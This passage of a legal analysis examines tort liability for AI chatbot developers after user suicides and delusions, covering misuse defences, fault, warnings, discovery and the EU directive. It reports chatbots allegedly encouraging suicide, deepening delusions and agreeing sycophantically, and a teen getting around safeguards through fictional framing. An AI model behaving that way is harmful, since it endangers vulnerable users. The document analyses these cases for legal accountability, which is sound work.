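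Plaintiffs may also look to criminal law. Four of the eight suits described in the San Francisco coordination motion plead negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, so its legislature evidently doesn't think the victim's choice settles who is responsible. Ayanian quotes messages in which ChatGPT allegedly told Zane Shamblin, on the morning he died, to rest easy and that he "did good". A person who wrote those messages might well have broken the statute. But a plaintiff would have to show that someone at the company acted deliberately.

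### Misuse and the terms of use

In a filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company argues that he broke its terms by getting round its safeguards.

The adjectives in that list mean different things. A company can make a use unauthorised by prohibiting it, but that doesn't make the use unforeseeable. In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A suicidal user asking a chatbot about suicide is not extraordinary in that way, and OpenAI had written instructions for the situation.

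Presenting a dangerous request as fiction is also a familiar trick. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Adam it could help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". When it later resisted a question and gave him crisis resources, he said he was building a character, and it answered.

The misuse defence is stronger against a determined adult who copies a long technical prompt from a forum to disable the safeguards and never mentions being in distress. Developers can foresee this kind of misuse too. But a developer that has tested its safeguards against prompts like this may have taken reasonable care, in which case it doesn't need the defence.

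OpenAI's terms also require users under eighteen to have a parent's permission. If Adam didn't have it, he broke a rule he may never have read. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age, which would have given OpenAI the information it needed to apply the rule itself. Terms under which users give up all claims raise a separate issue, and minors can generally cancel their contracts.

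### Dividing the fault

A user's carelessness more often reduces damages than defeats a claim. Under comparative fault, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault. If Nora's losses are $4 million and jurors find her 30% at fault, she gets $2.8 million. In California, she would recover something even if she were 90% at fault, and the same approach applies to strict liability claims. Since 2023, Florida has barred most negligence plaintiffs who are more than half at fault from recovering damages.

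Other people can also bear a share of the fault. OpenAI's statement that people ignored Adam's cries for help is relevant to what would have happened anyway, but it could also shift some of the fault to those people. In a California negligence case, a defendant pays for noneconomic losses, such as the loss of a son's companionship, only in proportion to its own fault.

The law holds young users to a lower standard of care. Jurors compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so a sixteen-year-old who confides in and trusts a chatbot that seems warm and knowledgeable may not be careless at all. The user's age does not lower the developer's standard, and a developer that knows teenagers use its product has to plan for what teenagers do.

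Courts have traditionally made less allowance for mental illness, holding a mentally ill adult to the same standard as a healthy one. Many are more lenient when the mentally ill adult is the injured party, and most lenient when the defendant had a duty to protect that person from self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient who had taken an overdose jumped from a hospital window. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to reduce her damages because the hospital had a duty to prevent that act.

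The reasoning also applies to a chatbot company if its breach was helping a user with suicide after he had disclosed his plans, even though the company hasn't taken charge of him as a hospital takes charge of a patient. It would be odd to find the company careless for ignoring his condition and then blame him for having it.

What the user disclosed therefore matters a great deal. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If the logs match his account, his illness makes the harm easier to foresee and makes it harder to blame him for relying on the answers. A developer has much less to act on when a user hides every sign of illness.

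### When a warning is enough

A developer may argue that it warned users about the risk. That argument is weak unless the warning identified the danger, reached the person who needed it, and could have changed what that person did.

Plaintiffs face the same test when they claim a warning was missing. Victor Motus killed himself after starting the antidepressant Zoloft, and his widow argued that Pfizer should have warned about suicide. She lost in *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004) because she couldn't show that a better warning would have changed the prescription, as his doctor hadn't read the warnings Pfizer did provide.

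A warning also doesn't excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out, because a safer design protects people even when they are distracted or overconfident. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when it exploded. A label on the tyre warned against doing this, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court still upheld a finding that the tyre was defective, because a safer design was available.

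ChatGPT carries a standing notice that it can make mistakes, and in its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI cites an FAQ that tells users to verify what the chatbot writes. Such notices are reasonable protection against a wrong date in a history essay. They would have done almost nothing for Nora, because they don't mention despair or dependence and she had seen the same line every night until it meant nothing to her. She also had no fact to check, because the chatbot was agreeing with her about her own life.

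The notice about mistakes is closer to the actual risk in the suit over Bowen Wan's death, which Law360 reported, because a wrong schedule for reducing anti-seizure medication is a mistake in the ordinary sense. But the notice is too general to warn users that stopping the drug can be fatal, and putting a detailed, confident schedule directly above the notice encourages them to trust the schedule. A specific warning in the conversation would be much better. Declining to draw up the schedule, while still explaining one that a doctor had prescribed, would be even better and would inconvenience other patients little.

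OpenAI's 100 crisis referrals are stronger evidence of care than any notice, because they are specific and arrive at the right moment. But someone in crisis may be unable to act on a referral, and the model may follow it in the next message with an offer of further conversation or with the dangerous answer itself. Like the label on the tyre, a referral can't make up for that answer.

Families may be better placed than users to act on a warning. The Raines say an adequate warning would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use. Charbel Habib, whose fifteen-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, recalls in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the family "were not worried". He believes his son wouldn't have touched ChatGPT had he known there was a risk.

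Hindsight can distort a grieving parent's account of what he would have done, just as it can distort a juror's judgment. Still, a parent who thought of ChatGPT as a homework tool would plausibly have reacted if told plainly that teenagers confide in it about suicide and that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI published the point about safeguards on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. If it knew earlier, it could easily have told parents, though it might have lost some users.

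## Proving that care was or was not taken

The families suing OpenAI need the company's internal files to learn when it discovered that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Nora has the same problem. She has her copy of the chats, but the company has the test results, the emails about the release, and the log showing that nobody opened the flag in the third week.

A developer needs the same files to defend itself. In its answer to the Raine family, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model "passed that testing". OpenAI could hardly ask jurors to believe this if it refused to show the family's lawyers the tests.

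### What each kind of record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show | How a claimant could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team records | Testers looked for dangerous behaviour, and what they found | How often ordinary users meet it | If nobody acted on a finding, the company knew of the danger and left it |
| Harm evaluations | How often the model failed on defined conversations, before and after a change | How it behaves in conversations unlike the test | The company left out long conversations, or released the model despite a bad score |
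| Release decisions, with dissents | Who weighed which risks, and on what evidence | That the decision was right | A manager overruled a warning to meet a launch date |
| Monitoring data | How quickly staff read flags, and how the model behaves in real use | Harm that the classifiers missed, or what users did afterwards | The company could see that this user was in danger |
| Incident reviews | The company looked for causes and corrected them | Whether it should have prevented the first incident | An earlier, similar incident put the company on notice |
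| Outside audits | Someone independent checked the company's work | Anything outside the audit's scope | The company ignored the advice, or kept suicide out of the scope |

A red-team finding is evidence of care if the company acts on it, but if the company ignores it, the finding shows that it knew about the risk. Suppose a tester at Nora's company got the chatbot in March to answer a question like hers after the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts. An engineer finds the same failure in 2% of 3,000 test conversations. The company retrains the model, the rate falls to 0.1%, and a manager writes down why that is low enough for release and who will watch for the remaining cases. These records would be excellent evidence of care, although they would also prove that the company knew a few users might still get such an answer. But if someone had marked the tester's report "revisit after launch"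 and nobody had, the company would be in a worse position in court than if it had never run the test.

Keeping dissents out of the release file is risky because the people who objected can testify. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states suing OpenAI rely on whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that the company should have known of the dangers in its products. A written objection with a reasoned answer beside it looks much better to jurors than one they first hear about from a former employee. Somebody in a large company will object to almost every release, so a dissent proves little by itself. The important questions are what evidence the dissenter had and whether the decision-maker dealt with it.

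Even 3,000 tests without a failure do not rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. A claimant can also question an auditor's independence. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test models. Some of these people probably still own shares in those companies, and all of them need the developers' permission to access the models.

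### From the company's files to the courtroom

In discovery, each side can demand documents relevant to a claim or defence and can question the other side's employees under oath. Federal judges limit requests whose burden is out of proportion to the case. Courts usually protect trade secrets by restricting who may read a document, so a developer can't expect to withhold its test results just because they would be useful to competitors.

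Nora will also want other users' conversations, since one chat can't show how often the model fails. The copyright suits that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI in New York offer a precedent. In May 2025 the court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds both times. A sample of conversations about suicide would be smaller but more sensitive, and people in distress often mention details that a friend would recognise. A court might therefore let only a few experts read it.

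A company has to preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, a federal judge can order steps to make up for the disadvantage to the other side. But the judge can tell jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. For a chatbot, keeping the chat log isn't enough, because an expert trying to find out how the model usually answered people like Nora needs the same weights, system prompt, memory and classifier settings. The company may need them just as much, for example to show that a dangerous answer was a rare accident.

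Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After hackers stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm that the bank already had on retainer. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand it over, because the bank would have wanted much the same report without any lawsuit. For the same reason, a developer that routes its ordinary incident reviews through its lawyers will probably fail to keep them secret.

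The rules on hearsay (out-of-court statements that a party offers as proof of what they assert) favour the claimant. Nora can generally use the company's emails and reports against it. If the company wants to rely on its own records, it usually has to show that staff made them at the time as a regular part of their work. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered a statement its train driver gave two days after a collision. The US Supreme Court refused to admit it, because the railway's business was running trains and the statement was mainly useful for litigation. A test log from before the release should meet this requirement easily, but a memo written after Nora's injury about how careful everyone had been probably wouldn't.

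Jurors will need experts to explain all this. A judge first checks that an expert has enough data and has used a reliable method. Putting Nora's last question to the preserved model once would show very little, because a model's answers to the same question vary. Several hundred runs, with and without her earlier messages, would be decent evidence. Ramakrishnan expects claimants to have trouble finding such experts, partly because of the financial ties just described and partly because academics have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. Experts are probably easier to find for tests of how a chatbot treats people in distress, which university researchers already run, than for questions about how a company trained its model.

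### Repairs after the injury

Suppose that a month after Nora's injury, the company lowers the threshold at which its classifier sends a conversation to a reviewer. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops her from using that change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might put off a repair for fear that jurors would treat it as an admission of fault. A repair is also weak evidence of earlier fault, since the company may have only recently learned of the problem.

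If the company claims that a lower threshold wasn't feasible, the rule lets Nora use the change to show that it was. The rule also covers only measures that a company takes after the claimant's injury. OpenAI improved GPT-5 in October 2025, after Stein-Erik Soelberg's death, so his estate can't use those improvements in federal court to prove that OpenAI was careless in August. But paying customers could still use GPT-4o until February 2026. If one of them was harmed in November, the rule wouldn't exclude the October improvements, because OpenAI had made them before the injury.

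Many federal courts also let a jury see the investigation that led to a repair, even when they exclude evidence of the repair. So the jury might read a review concluding that the threshold was too high without hearing that the company then lowered it. For a new technology, the investigation seems to need protection more than the repair does, because an honest investigation may be worth more than any single repair.

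California's rule is narrower still, because it excludes evidence of later repairs only when that evidence is used to prove negligence or other fault. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a car accident blamed an aluminium gearbox, and the maker had since switched to iron. The California Supreme Court let jurors hear about the switch because he was claiming strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk more lawsuits just to keep a repair out of evidence. The families in the coordinated San Francisco cases can therefore argue that evidence of later safeguards should be admitted in their strict liability claims, while Soelberg's estate faces the federal rule.

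### Writing down the cost of safety

In May 1972 Lily Gray's new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the judgment in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

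The jurors knew from Ford's own crash tests that the fuel system could fail in a low-speed collision. They heard that for $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 miles an hour. They also saw a 1971 report that recommended postponing better fuel tank protection from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million. The appeal court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Ford's better-known comparison of total costs and benefits was in a different document, which the trial judge kept from the jury. Ford had prepared it for a federal regulator, and it covered fuel leaks in rollovers across the whole industry.

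Even so, many companies concluded that they should never put such a calculation in writing. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether they were right. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each read an account of a car accident. The accounts varied in whether and how the carmaker had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done an analysis, even a sound one, and they awarded more when it had put a higher value on life, as government agencies do. One likely reason for the higher awards is that participants started from the company's own figure and went above it to make their point.

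Viscusi opens with a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns suffered in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, multiplied 500 deaths a year in vehicle fires by $200,000 each and divided the total by 41 million cars, getting about $2.40 a car. The claimants' lawyers put the cost of a safer design at $8.59 a car.

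These results are awkward for negligence law, because the Hand formula requires companies to make this kind of comparison. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the results were unsurprising, given the outrage over the $11 safety feature that Ford left out of the Pinto. The experiment also asked people to decide alone after reading a summary, but deliberation might not help, since mock juries in other experiments gave larger and less predictable awards after discussing the case. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticised a related study by Reid Hastie and Viscusi for failing to justify taking such decisions away from juries. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than ordinary citizens did, which is at least a reason for judges to review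 large awards closely.

A developer should still compare costs and benefits. Without a comparison, its staff would have to choose between two suicide-risk detectors by instinct, and it could say little to a jury that asked why it chose the less sensitive one. How it presents the comparison probably matters. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that the size of awards depended on how a company presented its analysis, although jurors still punished it for weighing risk against cost. A memo that sets $5 of staff time against a small chance of a death will look callous. Describing what false alarms do to the users who get them would be more accurate and easier to defend.

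Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, not just carelessness. Conscious disregard for other people's safety can qualify. A senior figure in the company must also have taken part in the conduct or approved it, so claimants have a strong reason to look for executives' names in the model's release records.

### The social media trials of 2026

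In March 2026, two juries considered what social media companies had known about the risks to young users. The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a twenty-year-old whom the court called K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. She blamed the platforms' design for her depression and her distress about her appearance.

Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the internal Meta documents that the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury. According to one, the company had to "bring them in as tweens" if it wanted to succeed with teenagers. Another showed that eleven-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was thirteen. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that young users' safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would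 keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. The plaintiff's own records supported the companies' defense, because her medical records described abuse at home and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems.

The jury found for K.G.M. and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, 70% of it against Meta. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors found that YouTube was negligent in its design or operation and that this was a substantial factor in her harm. They also found that YouTube knew or should have known both that it was dangerous to minors and that users wouldn't realise this, and that a reasonable platform would have warned them. Good Morning America reports that the jurors split ten to two on every question. A California civil verdict needs nine votes.

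K.G.M. could have won against YouTube without proving what anyone at the company actually knew, because a finding that it "should have known" was enough for liability. The internal documents probably mattered more for punitive damages, but the verdict form doesn't show which ones persuaded the jury. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

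The New Mexico case, which ended a day earlier, was about deception, not negligence. MLex reports that the state contrasted Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety with internal research the company had largely kept secret. The jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta said it would appeal. Quartz reports that jurors reached the $375 million penalty by counting 37,500 violations under each of two provisions, at $5,000 apiece, and that one juror said the count was their estimate of how many New Mexico teenagers Meta had affected.

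After that, companies mostly settled. In August, less than ten days into a trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). In early November, Snap settled with two teenagers just before opening statements, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had done the same. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes Sarah Gardner, a long-time critic of Snap, who believes the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. She is guessing at Snap's motive, and a settlement is not an admission. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies had decent arguments on causation, but that such subtle arguments are hard to make to a jury.

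Chatbot cases will probably combine the evidence differently. Meta's documents could show that it wanted young users and knew how strongly Instagram held their attention, but not what Instagram did to K.G.M. Nora's log shows each answer she received, so she needs internal documents less for causation and more to prove what the company knew. If her lawyers found a plan to increase the time that lonely users spend with the chatbot, it would serve much the same purpose as the memo about tweens.

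### What the claimant has to prove

Nora has to prove that each part of her negligence claim is more likely true than not, which is called the burden of persuasion. Before that, she has to meet the burden of production by offering enough evidence to get the case to a jury. The burden of production is the more immediate problem if she can't afford experts or the company's files contain little evidence.

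Courts sometimes treat the accident itself as evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man walking past. He couldn't say what the workers upstairs had done wrong, but the English court held that barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". An older version of the rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Under the third Restatement, it is enough that accidents of that type ordinarily happen because of negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant.

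Product liability law has a related rule, the malfunction doctrine. If a new refrigerator catches fire in ordinary use and the owner can rule out other likely causes, a jury may infer that it was defective without knowing which part failed.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar doctrine in negligence. If a claimant showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, the case would go to the jury, which could find for the claimant without further evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction: the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person had done it, or it violated a clear expectation of safety. Both definitions would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, or that confirms a plainly delusional belief that his family wants to murder him. A court could go further and make the company prove it had been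 careful.

The inference is only as good as the link between the failure and carelessness, which a simple calculation can show:

odds of carelessness after a failure = odds before × (failure rate if careless ÷ failure rate if careful)

Suppose that one developer in five is careless, so the odds of carelessness are 1 to 4, and that all developers handle the same number of conversations. If a careless developer's model urges a suicidal user on in one conversation in 1,000, and a careful developer's model does so in one in 100,000, then a single such failure raises the odds of carelessness to 25 to 1, or a 96% chance. But if the complaint is that the model agreed too readily, the rates might be 40% for careless developers and 20% for careful ones. The odds of carelessness then rise only to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance, which isn't enough to prove it.

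So the doctrine suits shocking failures that ordinary testing would almost eliminate, but not sycophancy. The factual answer Nora received after disclosing suicidal thoughts would probably qualify, but six weeks of warm agreement wouldn't, so she would still need the company's files for that part of her case. Some scholars worry that a malfunction doctrine would give claimants less reason to uncover and publicise a company's failures. Ramakrishnan replies that claimants would still want that evidence to win larger damages, and that it would be unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others.

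None of this proves that carelessness caused the injury, but strong evidence of carelessness can help prove that too. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a hospital had told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. Nobody had studied the drug at that dose. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that such an overdose is careless because it raises the chance of harmful side effects, so when a harmful side effect follows, jurors may infer that the overdose caused it. On that reasoning, a jury could infer that ignoring Nora's flag contributed to her injury. But Nora couldn't count on that inference in California, where Marianne Saelzler lost her case over the broken gates despite good evidence of carelessness. Some states also presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but California hasn't adopted that presumption.

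### Evidence under the European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive deals with these problems of proof by statute. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and software that a company substantially modifies after that date may count as a new product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

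Discovery is much more limited in most European countries than in the United States, so the disclosure rules are a bigger change than they may look. A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters for evidence such as evaluation results. The company can also ask the claimant for evidence.

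Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent the type of harm the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when a case is so technically complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

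If Nora had lived in Lisbon and used a chatbot released in 2027, she might have called the factual answer an obvious malfunction. For the weeks of agreement, she could have argued that the model's complexity entitled her to the easier standard. She would still have needed to show that a defect was likely, and national courts could differ considerably on what "likely" means.

A company can't escape liability under the directive by proving that it was careful, but it still needs its records to rebut the presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The directive's only provision on later repairs is that a product isn't defective merely because a better version came out afterwards. This is weaker protection than Rule 407, because a claimant can still use the update as one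 piece of evidence among several.

The directive leaves open what happens when a company never ran the relevant test. A court can order the company to compile evidence it already has, but not to produce results that don't exist.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Tort law can discourage companies from testing their models, which Ramakrishnan considers one of its most serious weaknesses as a way to govern AI. A test that finds a fault gives claimants evidence that the model can cause the harm. If the company doesn't fix the fault, the same test proves that it knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs, chemicals and cars also have this reason to avoid testing, but regulators can demand tests and reports from them. AI developers face much less of this regulation.

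An example with invented figures shows why a company might be tempted not to test. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden fault that would do $100 million of harm and cost $40 million to fix. Without the company's own tests, claimants would recover only about $20 million. If the company tests and finds the fault, it will fix it, because otherwise it would have to pay for all the harm plus punitive damages.

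- If it doesn't test, it expects to pay 10% of $20 million, or $2 million.
- If it does test, it expects to pay 10% of $40 million, or $4 million, plus the small cost of the test.

A company that cared only about money wouldn't run the test, even though the fix would cost $40 million and prevent $100 million of harm. Replacing negligence with strict liability wouldn't necessarily change that, because claimants would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and evidence that the company knew of the risk would still increase what juries award.

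Companies can be tempted to suppress research that could be used against them in court. In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect that advice. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any research. Companies also have other motives, and the large AI developers do publish unflattering results about their own models.

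### Making it safer to investigate

The existing duty to test partly corrects the incentive. In the example, testing becomes the cheaper choice once claimants can expect to recover more than 40% of their losses from a company that didn't test. They can recover that much if their experts can still run the missing test on the old model. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or didn't hire credible outside investigators.

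These penalties apply only after somebody has noticed the harm, sued and won. They work reasonably well for a fault that leaves a damning chat log, but much less well for a harm that no single user could detect and only the developer has the data to find, such as a model making suicide slightly more likely among millions of people.

Protected reporting, by contrast, makes it safe to record bad news. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and regulators generally can't use those reports to punish them. A 2005 federal law gives similar protection to hospitals' safety analyses. Another federal law keeps some of the information that local governments compile about dangerous roads out of lawsuits. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), which arose from a fatal crash at a junction that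 the county had wanted federal money to improve.

Without a statute, developers can't expect much protection for their internal safety reviews. In 1992 the federal appeals court for California refused to create a privilege for routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies already have plenty of reasons to conduct them. Protecting such records could also deprive Nora of evidence she needs, since the document a company most wants to keep from her may be the one that proves her case. A company could also try to put everything embarrassing into the protected file. A sensible law would protect the company's analysis of what went wrong and its reports to a safety body, but not the chat logs, the test results or the model. Nora's experts could then rebuild much of the case without reading engineers' candid remarks about one another's mistakes.

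A safe harbour would protect a developer from liability if it met an agreed standard. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by the policy writer Dean Ball, describes two versions. In one, developers would accept a central regulator, which might be private, in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. In the other, companies or a standards body would write down best practices, and a developer that followed them would be safe from negligence claims. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and accept the risk of a lawsuit. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes California's SB 813, which would have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards.

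Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems, argues that trials are a poor way to set these standards, because juries aren't experts and verdicts come years after the decisions at issue. Chatbot litigation supports the point about timing, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any jury had considered whether releasing it was careless.

Finding reliable certifiers would be difficult. AI Frontiers warns of a shortage of qualified auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer. If developers can choose their certifier, certifiers also have a reason to be lenient. Ball has the opposite worry, that courts would gradually weaken the protection, as they have with other limits on liability.

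Complete immunity would also remove a developer's reason to look for harms missing from the certifier's list. A certificate issued in early 2024 would very likely not have covered delusions. Certification would work better as a presumption of care, limited to the harms the certifier tested for. A developer that hid a bad result from the certifier should lose that presumption. Developers would then have a reason to run the test and share the result, and Nora could still try to show that the company had ignored her flag.

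Ramakrishnan prefers regulation before release, with a legal duty to investigate risks and with government officials or independent experts who can check the work. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that such rules might be premature, but now favors them, citing the emergence of dangerous capabilities. Requiring every company to test removes the advantage of ignorance in the example above, because the company can no longer choose the $2 million option.

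However, regulators would have to get most of their expertise from the companies they supervise, and Ball thinks the most obvious danger of a central regulator is its politics. Waiting for approval would also be a problem for a product that changes every few weeks. If OpenAI had needed approval for its October 2025 update, users in distress would have spent longer with the worse version. A regulator could avoid much of that delay by requiring developers to run specified tests and file the results, and by reserving its power to block releases for the few models or changes that present a serious new danger. The tests would also have to cover suicide and delusions, which the American state laws on catastrophic risk don't cover.
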